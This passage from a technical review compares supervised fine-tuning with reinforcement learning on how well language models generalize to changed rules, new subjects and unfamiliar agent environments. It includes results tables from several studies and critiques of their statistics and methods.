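| Navigation, text | New turning commands | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | New turning commands | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards, images | Black suits to red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
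| Navigation, images | New York to other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

For the new turning commands, the scores are the percentage of single steps the model got right. The other rows give the percentage of whole hands or routes completed correctly. One wrong step fails a route. In the image version with new commands, RL got 45% of the steps right, but neither method completed more than 1% of routes.

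The evidence that SFT did harm is stronger than the evidence that RL helped, at least in the card game. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a test set of 234 hands. On a test set of that size, RL's 3.5-point gain in the text version would be 8 hands. The standard error of the difference would be about 3 points if the two scores were independent samples, so the gain could easily be chance. SFT's fall from 11.5% to 3.4% would be more than three times its own standard error.

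RL also improved the model far more on the trained card values than on the new ones. Jin and colleagues list gains of 15.3 points on the trained values and 3.5 on the new ones, so the second gain was 23% as large as the first. In text navigation, the corresponding gains were 15.0 and 11.0 points, so the second was 73% as large.

The visual results also need careful interpretation. The test in other cities has only 18 routes. RL raised the number completed from 3 to 14 (78%), a clear improvement and well above the previous best result of 44%, but SFT's decline from 3 to 2 is too small to mean much. In the image version of the card game, SFT never learned the task properly. Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT configurations, and none exceeded 30% on familiar hands. They suspect that SFT fits the reasoning tokens and neglects the few tokens that identify the cards, but they did not test this.

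RL improved the model's recognition of the cards, while further SFT made it worse. Shin (2026), in a review also titled *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, considers this one of the paper's strongest arguments for RL because the improvement came without explicit visual supervision. But the reward in the image version subtracts 1.5 points whenever the model misreads the cards, so RL trained recognition directly.

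### Revision, and where RL failed

RL improved the score under the new card values more when the model had more attempts. Chu and colleagues repeated the text experiment with different limits on attempts and the same amount of computation. RL raised the new-rule score by 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five, and 5.99 with ten. Most of RL's advantage over the starting checkpoint therefore came from a setup in which the model practiced responding to a checker during training and could do so again in the test.

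The SFT model had no such practice. To test whether this explained its failure, Chu and colleagues ran SFT on prompts that included earlier mistakes and the checker's messages. Performance under the new rule still declined, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself rather than its data. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) draws the same conclusion from this experiment. The added data varied the attempts, but the jack, queen and king always counted as 10, so the experiment did not test whether a model trained with SFT on several rules would perform well under a new one.

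When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model in the text card game, without SFT first, every run failed. The base model wrote long, unstructured replies, in one case a Python program to search for a formula, so the checker could not extract an answer to reward. DeepSeek-R1's developers found that RL could work without SFT, and Chu and colleagues attribute the different result to the different base model.

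RL also could not fix a model after too much SFT. In the image version of the navigation task, RL started from a checkpoint that got less than 1% of steps right under the new commands, and the score did not recover. In one failure, the prompt listed "left", "right" and the two slight turns as the available directions, and the route instruction was to turn right to face northwest. The model answered "northwest", the command it would have used in training.

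### One hand under two rules

A single hand of cards shows why a low score under a new rule is ambiguous. Take a queen, a 4, a 3 and a 2. Under the training rule the queen counts as 10, and a correct answer is

$$10 \times 3 - 4 - 2 = 24.$$

Under the new rule the queen counts as 12, and a correct answer is

$$12 \times (4+2) \div 3 = 24.$$

A model that ignores the changed instruction will write the first formula. Its arithmetic is right, but the checker rejects the formula because no card is worth 10. A model that reads the new rule but reuses the old pattern will write $12 \times 3 - 4 - 2$, which is 30. The success rate is zero in both cases, but the first model failed to apply an instruction, while the second failed to find a new solution.

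In the example test prompts that Chu and colleagues print for the card game, the task description gives the new values, but the answer template still says that the jack, queen and king count as 10. If the prompts in the experiment had the same inconsistency, a model that wrote 10 was following part of its instructions. The navigation example has no such contradiction, and SFT's performance fell even more on that task.

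### A prompt that never changes

Lin and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the text card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Their first SFT runs used examples that gave answers without reasoning. They measured both success and validity, which is whether an answer follows the instructions in the prompt. In Sokoban with the commands renamed 1 to 4, any of those numbers is valid, even if it is a bad move. In the card game, a valid answer is a properly formed formula that uses the stated card values, even if the result isn't 24.

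Validity under new instructions started high and fell rapidly during SFT, except for Qwen in the card game, where it stayed moderate. So the models could follow the new instructions before fine-tuning but lost much of that ability during it.

Lin and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never varied. A model must use the positions of the boxes to predict the answer in Sokoban, and these change between examples, but the list of commands is always the same, so a model can predict every training answer without reading it. The same is true of the sentence that sets the card values.

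They tested this with "fake environments", which pair the new instructions with the old grading. For example, the prompt might require an answer of 1, 2, 3 or 4, while the program accepts only "up", "down", "left" and "right". A model scores zero if it follows the prompt, and as well as it did in training if it ignores the new instruction. The table gives success rates in percent for answer-only SFT. The new instructions are the numbered commands in Sokoban and face cards worth 5 in the card game.

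| Model and task | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Sokoban | 92 | 0 | 90 |
| Qwen, Sokoban | 98 | 0 | 93 |
| Llama, cards | 71 | 0 | 68 |
| Qwen, cards | 61 | 23 | 1 |

In three of the four cases, the model played almost as well as before but gave its answers under the old rule, so a score of zero would wrongly suggest that it had lost the skill. The exception was Qwen in the card game. Its score under the new card values was far below its score on the familiar task, but the answers it gave after the change were almost never correct under the old values, so ignoring the instruction cannot explain most of the loss.

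### Varied prompts and written reasoning

If a model learns to ignore an instruction because it never changes, varying the instruction should help. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words and explained in the prompt what each word meant. In the card game, they used several sets of values for the face cards, such as all 8, all 9, or 7, 8 and 9. They also tried SFT on examples with a chain of thought (CoT), and then combined CoT with the varied instructions.

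The RL baseline began with ten steps of SFT on the CoT examples and continued with GRPO. In the table, "renamed" means the numbered commands and "hardest" means a larger Sokoban grid with two boxes. The column names "all 5" and "11–13" are the new values of the face cards, and Chu and colleagues used 11–13 in their test. All scores are success rates in percent.

| Model | Training | Sokoban, familiar | Renamed | Hardest | Cards, familiar | All 5 | 11–13 | Five cards |
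|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen | SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen | SFT, CoT | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| Qwen | SFT, varied prompts and CoT | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| Qwen | RL | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama | SFT, answers only | 92 | 0 | 8 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
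| Llama | SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 91 | 12 | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama | SFT, CoT | 99 | 43 | 24 | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| Llama | SFT, varied prompts and CoT | 99 | 95 | 30 | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| Llama | RL | 43 | 28 | 2 | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varied prompts almost eliminated the failure on renamed Sokoban commands, and success in the fake environments fell to zero. This is strong evidence for the fixed-prompt explanation. However, varied prompts alone barely helped on the rule change that Chu and colleagues tested, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Llama's score on that rule rose only to 6, whereas its score with face cards worth 5 rose from 0 to 64.

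The likely reason is that the larger values never appeared in training. There are only 715 different sets of four values from 1 to 10, and some of them cannot make 24, so the 10,000 training hands probably cover most of the solvable ones. If the queen counts as 5, the hand Q, 4, 3, 2 has the same values as 5, 4, 3, 2, and a model that saw the second hand in training can reuse the solution $(5+4+3) \times 2$. If the queen counts as 12, no training hand has the same values. Answer-only SFT may therefore have taught the models either something close to a table of solutions or arithmetic that works only on familiar numbers, and the scores are consistent with both.

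Including written reasoning in the training examples improved scores on the larger values. With CoT examples and a single fixed prompt, both models scored 86 on the 11–13 test, so a fixed prompt alone is not enough to make SFT fail. The severe failures occurred when the prompt was fixed and the examples also contained no reasoning. Ren and colleagues point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought. That may also explain why Chu and colleagues' RL model reached only 15% on a test where the RL baselines of Lin and colleagues reached 76% and 80%.

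CoT training did not fully fix instruction following in Sokoban. When Lin and colleagues renamed the commands with unrelated symbols, such as an asterisk and the letter M, Qwen scored 22 after CoT training, compared with 55 after RL. Combining CoT with varied prompts raised the score to 100.

They also tried penalizing distance from the original model during SFT. With one such penalty, Llama's score on the numbered commands rose from 0 to 44, but its score on the familiar commands fell from 92 to 78. In the card game, the same penalty cut its score on the familiar version from 71 to 10.

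### How fair the comparison with RL is

SFT with varied prompts and CoT beat the RL baseline on every test in the table except the five-card test with Llama. But no RL run used varied prompts, so SFT had a data advantage. SFT with CoT and a fixed prompt is a closer match to the RL baseline, and it beat RL on 21 of the paper's 24 tests of changed instructions and harder puzzles across both models.

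The SFT side of that comparison also depended on RL. Lin and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-8B, with RL on each task, sampled 16 answers per prompt from it, and kept the correct ones as CoT examples. Their results show that SFT can pass on a skill that still works when the rules change, but not that developers could have produced such good examples without RL. The RL baseline for Llama in Sokoban was also weak, at 43% on familiar puzzles, so its low scores elsewhere partly reflect a failure to learn the task.

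Lin and colleagues reported each method's checkpoint with the best average score across the tests, including the OOD ones. This favors methods whose OOD scores peak and then decline. A developer who doesn't know what will change after training could not choose a checkpoint this way.

### What RL restores after SFT

Chu and colleagues compared RL with SFT after a long period of training, and another reply to their paper focuses on this choice of checkpoint. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) tracked performance on the new card values during SFT and then applied RL. Llama-3.2-11B reached 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end, and recovered to 15.4% after RL. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 19.7% to 17.1% and back to 19.7%. If the test again had 234 hands, Llama solved 20 fewer hands by the end of SFT and 15 more after RL, while Qwen's drop and recovery were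 only 6 hands each.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, the fuller study from the same group, explains the early peak. In its main experiment, Llama learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, and its new-rule score peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100. Between those points, the model became worse at converting face cards to 11, 12 and 13, but better at finding a formula once it had the right numbers. The better arithmetic outweighed the worse reading of the rule at first but not later, even as accuracy on the trained rule kept rising. This agrees with the decline in validity that Lin and colleagues measured.

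Jin and colleagues then started RL from many SFT checkpoints. The table shows some of their results, in percent, for Qwen with GRPO on the text card game.

| SFT checkpoint | Trained rule, before RL | Trained rule, after RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 63.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
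| 1,200 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| 1,500 | 61.1 | 67.5 | 14.1 | 7.7 |

RL raised the new-rule score when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any of the eight outside that range. Starting from checkpoint 1,500, RL raised the trained-rule score by 6.4 points and lowered the new-rule score by the same amount, the pattern Chu and colleagues associated with SFT. The best new-rule score after RL only matched the best new-rule score during SFT.

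They attribute the limits to the balance of rewards, because RL needs a mix of better and worse answers. In their main experiment with Llama and PPO, RL helped when the SFT model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of familiar hands. In a separate run, they applied GRPO directly to Qwen-2.5-7B for 400 steps. The model's scores on competition mathematics rose slightly, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 33.9% to 15.2%.

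RL may repair the damage by rewarding any correct answer. Under the training rule, the hand Q, 4, 3, 2 can be solved with $10 \times 3 - 4 - 2$ or $10 + 4 \times 3 + 2$. If the SFT example uses the first formula, training makes it more likely at the expense of the second, whereas a checker rewards both. Jin and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't isolate the effect of rewarding any correct answer.

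Their analysis of the model's parameters locates the change made by fine-tuning but doesn't explain why SFT and RL differ. Any matrix of parameters can be decomposed into directions, called singular vectors, and a strength for each, called a singular value. Fine-tuning hardly changed the strengths, and resetting them had almost no effect on either score. Resetting some of the directions restored part of Llama's new-rule performance, while Qwen changed much less. But because the strengths hardly changed, nearly all of what the model learned must lie in the directions, and resetting all of them would amount to undoing the fine-tuning.

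The comparison behind the claim that RL rarely exceeds the SFT peak also favors SFT. Jin and colleagues found the peak by testing many checkpoints on the new rule and taking the highest score. With 234 hands, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the highest of many such scores probably overstates the model's true performance. The SFT peak also comes when the model is still poor at the task. At checkpoint 100, Qwen solved only 20% of hands under the trained rule. Starting RL at checkpoint 800 produced a much better model overall, with the same new-rule score and 48% on the trained rule.

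### Which meaning of "memorizes" fits the evidence

Chu and colleagues define memorization as producing near-exact copies of training examples. They inferred it from the failure under new rules and did not measure copying. In the card game, answer-only SFT may have come close to this kind of memorization, since it succeeded mostly on number combinations covered in training. A near-perfect score on familiar hands would not rule out memorization, because most of those combinations were in the training data.

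The evidence best supports a narrower reading of "SFT memorizes". After SFT on a fixed prompt and bare answers, a model often keeps the skill itself but tends to apply the rule it was trained on, even when the prompt states a different one. The fake environments show this tendency most directly. The model that answered "northwest" when told to use left and right also shows it.

The evidence does not support the broader claim that SFT inherently learns examples instead of rules. Ordinary SFT with the same loss generalized well once the examples included reasoning and the instructions varied. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes SFT's generalization as dependent on conditions such as long reasoning and good data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that SFT matched RL on general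 reasoning when it trained on as many sampled answers as RL did.

RL does not guarantee that a model will follow a changed rule either. When every prompt contains the same instruction, a model earns the same reward whether it reads the instruction or assumes it, so RL gives it no direct incentive to keep reading. The runs from late SFT checkpoints show that the ability to follow a changed rule can decline further during RL. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found a similar failure in OpenAI's o3 and in Qwen3-32B, reasoning models of a kind that developers train heavily with RL. Given well-known puzzles with a condition changed, the models often fell back on the familiar solution, even when they had understood the new condition.

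## Transfer to new subjects and environments

Mathematics answers are easy to check, so developers often train reasoning on mathematics and hope that other abilities improve too. This kind of transfer is harder than adapting to a changed card rule, because none of the test tasks appear in the training data. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reported that RL on mathematics improved performance on a wide range of other tasks, while SFT on the same problems often worsened it. Later experiments found that SFT can also transfer widely, and some found that much of RL's advantage came from differences in the data the two methods learn from.

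### Training on mathematics, testing on other subjects

Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Models trained with RL transferred more of their improvement in math to other tasks than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, regardless of size or model family. But the models also differed in training data and developer, so the team then ran a controlled experiment.

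It used Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained with GRPO, which rewarded correct final answers. Two other copies were trained with SFT on correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, one set with its long "thinking" mode on and the other with it off. The table shows selected scores, in percent.

| Test | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
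|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

SFT with thinking nearly matched RL on mathematics and science. The large differences were in programming, where RL improved the model while SFT made it worse, and in tasks that need little reasoning. On IFEval, SFT cut the score by 27 points, while RL left it unchanged. The SFT model also tended to deliberate unnecessarily. When asked to write a short resignation email, it used many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that the base model would have ranked lower.

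To put a number on transfer, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index. It divides the average relative gain on a group of other tasks by the average relative gain on mathematics:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{other}}}{G_{\text{math}}}, \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{a_i}{b_i} - 1\right).$$

Here $G$ is the average relative gain on a group of $n$ tests, and $b_i$ and $a_i$ are the scores on test $i$ before and after training. An index of 50 means that the relative gain on the other tasks was half the relative gain on mathematics. This index is the "share of the improvement that carries over" from the first section. Relative gains give heavy weight to tests on which the base model scored badly, and ACPBench alone supplies 87% of RL's total relative gain on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests. The index also divides by the gain on mathematics, so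 it can be very large for a model that learns little mathematics. The SFT model without thinking, the weakest of the three at mathematics, therefore has an index of 741.5 on those four tests, compared with 79.6 for RL.

The paper reports an index of 68.6 for SFT with thinking on the same tests, but applying the formula to the published scores gives about 86 for that model and 84 for RL, which are roughly equal. The two methods do differ on tasks that need little reasoning, where the index is +29.3 for RL and −41.2 for SFT with thinking.

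Some of that second difference may come from how the answers were scored. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% probably means that the scoring program could not find a "yes" or "no" in the form it expected, rather than that the model misjudged nearly every statement. That failure would still matter to a user who needs answers in a fixed format, but it is much narrower than losing the ability to recognize a false statement.

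### When SFT on mathematics does transfer

Ren and colleagues used the same base model and took solutions from the same larger model. Their 20,480 training examples were mathematics problems with long reasoning traces, each ending in an answer that a checker had confirmed. They first trained for one epoch, or one pass through the data, and largely reproduced the earlier finding. Mathematics scores rose a lot, programming and science scores rose only a little, and instruction following got worse.

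Over eight epochs of training, scores on several unfamiliar tasks first fell, then recovered and ended above the base model's. The model's answers grew very long early in training, when it repeatedly explored approaches that led nowhere, and became shorter as accuracy returned. Anyone who evaluated the model during the dip would have concluded that SFT does not transfer.

The table compares the final model with the base model and with versions trained on three other datasets of about the same size. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. All scores are percentages.

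| SFT data | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions, reasoning removed | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Same problems, human solutions | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Arithmetic game, long reasoning | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

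The human solutions came from NuminaMath, a public collection that earlier studies of SFT had often used. They are short and uneven in quality, and they sometimes skip steps. SFT on them lowered all five scores, including the one for mathematics, and the scores recovered little or not at all with longer training. Poor results attributed to SFT in studies that used this collection could therefore have come from the examples.

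The arithmetic game is Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. It contains no science or programming and almost no mathematics beyond basic arithmetic. Yet SFT on reasoning traces from Countdown nearly tripled the score on competition mathematics and raised the science score by 9 points. Ren and colleagues think the model learned procedures such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and going back after a mistake. Results from another dataset, of programming problems with long reasoning, support this. Training on it raised the AIME score to 60.3%, close to the 66.0% from training on mathematics.

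A number game cannot have taught the model any chemistry, so the science it used must have come from pretraining. This would explain why the same data helped weaker models less. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the long mathematics traces. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion models improved less, and the 1.7-billion model gained almost nothing or got worse, even in mathematics. Its answers also stayed long, as if it had learned the style of careful reasoning but not how to reason carefully. Size was not the only factor. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than the biggest Qwen model in the experiment but weaker at reasoning, and training on Countdown raised its score on a standard set of mathematics problems only from 53.7% to 54.5%.

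Scores here followed the opposite course to the one that Jin and colleagues saw in the card game, where the score under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then declined. The kind of shift probably explains the difference. Each further card example reinforces the old values of the face cards, which the test contradicts, whereas mathematics solutions don't conflict with chemistry questions. Longer training eventually did harm, but only under harsh settings. Over 16 epochs, most scores held steady or kept improving with the usual gradual reduction of the learning rate, but all of them fell when the learning rate was doubled and then held constant.

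The SFT results of Huan and colleagues differ greatly from those of Ren and colleagues, although both groups used the same base model and the same source of solutions. Ren and colleagues point to Huan and colleagues' shorter training, and their own one-epoch run supports this explanation for instruction following. But training length can't explain everything, because in another of Ren and colleagues' runs, one pass over the mathematics data in small batches gave a HaluEval score of 75.2%, compared with the 2.3% that Huan and colleagues reported. Differences in how the two groups extracted and graded answers probably matter as well. For example, Ren and colleagues deleted the model's thinking before they graded IFEval.

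These experiments show that SFT can transfer to new subjects, but almost none of the runs included RL, so they provide little evidence on whether SFT transfers as well as RL. The exception is a supplementary comparison with GRPO that used the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, two in mathematics and three in other subjects, but results on general abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues do not conclude that SFT is the better method. The two methods used different amounts of computation, and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. SFT also had worked solutions from a model more than twice the size, while GRPO had only the base model's own attempts. Some of the transfer was undesirable, since the same SFT made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

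### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

If SFT depends so heavily on its examples, RL might do better because of the answers it trains on. Hou and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and a public set of mathematics problems. GRPO raised the model's average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and its average on twelve other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

They then ran SFT on one correct answer per problem, taken either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the model trained with GRPO. Both kinds of SFT roughly matched RL on mathematics but not on the other tasks. The RL-trained model's answers transferred better than the stronger model's, perhaps because they were closer to what the base model would write. A mixture with 70% of answers from the RL-trained model and 30% from the stronger one did better still.

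One answer per problem is far less than RL uses. GRPO sampled eight answers to every problem, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the SFT data in steps:

- **Solvable problems only.** They kept one correct answer for each problem that the model had solved at least once during RL, about 10,000 in total. This was less data than before, but it transferred better.
- **As many correct answers as RL.** With about 39,000 correct answers, SFT came close to RL on the other reasoning tasks.
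- **As many answers of any kind as RL.** They added about 98,000 answers with wrong final results, for a total of about 138,000. SFT now matched RL.

Surprisingly, imitating wrong answers helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that this is because many of these answers contain correct steps before the mistake. A separate experiment that controlled for computation supported their explanation that the amount of data matters, not just the extra training that comes with more examples. At the largest size, training on a mixture of 90% answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger model transferred better than RL did.

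To examine what the extra answers add, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the solution methods in each answer and found 138 different methods, a few common and most rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used rare methods more often, and successfully, on questions outside mathematics. This is a correlation, since the larger datasets also contained more of everything else.

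They also prove a result for a very simple network that shows how coverage could matter. Each question has $K$ valid methods, and most SFT examples use the same one. Each test question requires a particular method. RL learns all the methods equally well, because every correct answer earns the reward. SFT succeeds on a test question if the required method makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers, but at most half the time if its share is $1/K$ or less. With 1,000 methods, these thresholds are about 14.5% and 0.1%. At most six methods can reach the higher threshold, so the positive result for SFT covers at most six of the 1,000. The result for RL is also idealized, because the network starts with no preference between methods and learns from the exact expected reward, whereas a real model strongly prefers some methods and learns only from the answers it samples.

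In these experiments, as in those by Lin and colleagues, the best SFT data came mostly from a model already trained with RL, so SFT did not make RL unnecessary.

The other caution is that some of what looks like transfer of reasoning may be a model learning to finish its answers properly. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score around 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the model trained on one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B 1.1%. As with HaluEval, a score as far below chance as 1.1% suggests that answers were in an unreadable form. MMLU-Pro and two other tests with large jumps account for about 8 of the 10 points that RL gained on the twelve tasks.

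### Leaving out the hard examples

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation, that the two methods effectively train on different data. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all of its sampled answers are right or all are wrong, so it trains mainly on problems of medium difficulty. SFT trains on every example, including those far beyond the model's current ability.

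Lu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that accept images as well as text. The models named the object in a photograph, or marked the part of an image that a phrase described. The model answered each training example eight times, and the researchers called the example easy if all eight answers were correct, hard if none was, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT separately on equal amounts of each kind. With the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT on hard photographs raised accuracy on familiar photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other artistic versions of the same objects. SFT on medium photographs raised accuracy on familiar photographs by about the same amount, and on ImageNet-R by 1.4 points.

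The next comparison used the full training set. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. ImageNet-A contains real photographs that tend to fool image classifiers. Ref-L4 and Lisa test the marking task on images and phrases unlike those in training.

| Training | Familiar photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Ref-L4 | Lisa | Average of the four OOD tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
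| SFT, all examples | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 57.6 |
| GRPO, all examples | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT, medium only | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 60.4 |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 61.1 |

SFT without the hard examples overtook GRPO on average and took between a third and a fifth of GRPO's time, even counting the time spent generating eight answers per example to sort them. Hard examples made up 13.5% of the photographs. When Lu and colleagues added enough of them to make up 5% of the data, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 3.7 points. They also found that hard examples produced much larger parameter updates, as expected, because the SFT loss pushes the model hardest towards answers to which it assigns low probability. Hou and colleagues likewise got better transfer by dropping the problems that the model never solved during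 RL.

The advantage over GRPO is less general than the averages suggest. It comes mostly from ImageNet-R, where GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply partway through training, so a different stopping point might have changed the ranking. With the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO kept a small lead on both unfamiliar marking tests. When Lu and colleagues trained all of that model's parameters instead of a small added set, GRPO beat SFT on medium examples by 5.6 points on ImageNet-R.

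The results show that filtering is enough to give SFT scores similar to RL's, but they don't establish that filtering is why RL generalizes. GRPO filters out easy examples as well as hard ones, yet SFT did best when it kept the easy ones, so the benefit seems to come from avoiding hard examples rather than focusing on medium ones. GRPO, unlike SFT, also had a KL penalty that kept the model near its starting point, and that penalty alone could have protected its performance on unfamiliar images.

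Lu and colleagues compared the two methods using answers from the same source. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on school-level problems with images, then tested it on six sets of reasoning questions. SFT on the model's own correct answers averaged 53.2%, and GRPO averaged 53.1%. SFT on medium-difficulty problems with solutions from a much larger model reached 55.3%.

### Where RL keeps its lead

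Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has learned the commands "jump twice" and "turn left" separately should be able to carry out "jump twice and turn left". *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* compares SFT with GRPO on eight tests of this kind, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The model translates commands or questions into a formal language, and none of the combinations in the test set appear in training.

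GRPO scored higher than SFT on all eight tests with both models. Most gains were small, often 1 to 4 points. The largest came on a test in which commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training. On that test, Llama's accuracy was 11.9% with SFT, 18.5% with GRPO using a reward for exact matches, and 23.4% with GRPO using a reward that also gave credit for the right parts and the right structure.

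This comparison is cleaner than most in one respect, because RL had no better answers to learn from than SFT did. Each command has a single correct translation, and the reward checks the model's answer against the same reference that SFT imitates. But GRPO started from a model that had already had some SFT, and its advantage was mainly in the first answer, where it made the correct combination more likely. The SFT model could usually produce that combination too, and the two models did about equally well when they could make many attempts.

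*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) studies how well language models predict their own behavior. In one task, the model is given a prompt and an edited version of it and must say whether the edit would change its answer. In one example, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrongly predicted that adding a misleading statement to an arithmetic problem would not change its answer, which went from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials. In other tasks, the model estimates how likely it is to be right, or how often its answers would have some feature.

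Zeng and colleagues scored each model by how much better it did than a simple guess. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always saying "no change" is right 95% of the time but earns no credit. RL on a mixture of these tasks improved all three trained models on problems from collections left out of training. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on a single task, its scores on the others often rose too, though unevenly. SFT on the same data did not transfer reliably. The model failed on kinds of questions missing from its training, and running RL after SFT did not fix this.

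This difference may arise because a model that sees only one form of question during SFT can learn to give that form of answer to everything, as the card-playing models did when the prompt never changed. RL's transfer also had limits. Training on longer conversations, where the model had to predict how a judge would grade its behavior, improved two models on the main tests and made the third worse. The gains also aren't evidence that the models gained insight into their own workings, because a model trained to predict another model's behavior sometimes predicted it better than the other model did.

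In the robot-control comparison from the first section, RL's lead was only slightly larger in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones. RL may do better at control mostly because the policy constantly has to recover from its own mistakes during training, whereas a policy trained only on successful demonstrations rarely encounters the situations its mistakes create.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

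The same consideration applies to language-model agents, which take many actions in a row and see the result of each. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five simulated environments: an online store (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), an item-crafting game (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld), and a grid world with simple instructions (BabyAI). Their main experiments used GRPO without an SFT comparison, so they show how far RL transfers but not whether it transfers further than SFT.

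Reinforcement learning transferred very well within a single environment. Xi and colleagues trained on only easy or only hard tasks. After training on easy shopping tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on easy tasks first, then hard ones, often worked best.

Transfer between environments was much weaker. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores out of 100 after training in a single environment.

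| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

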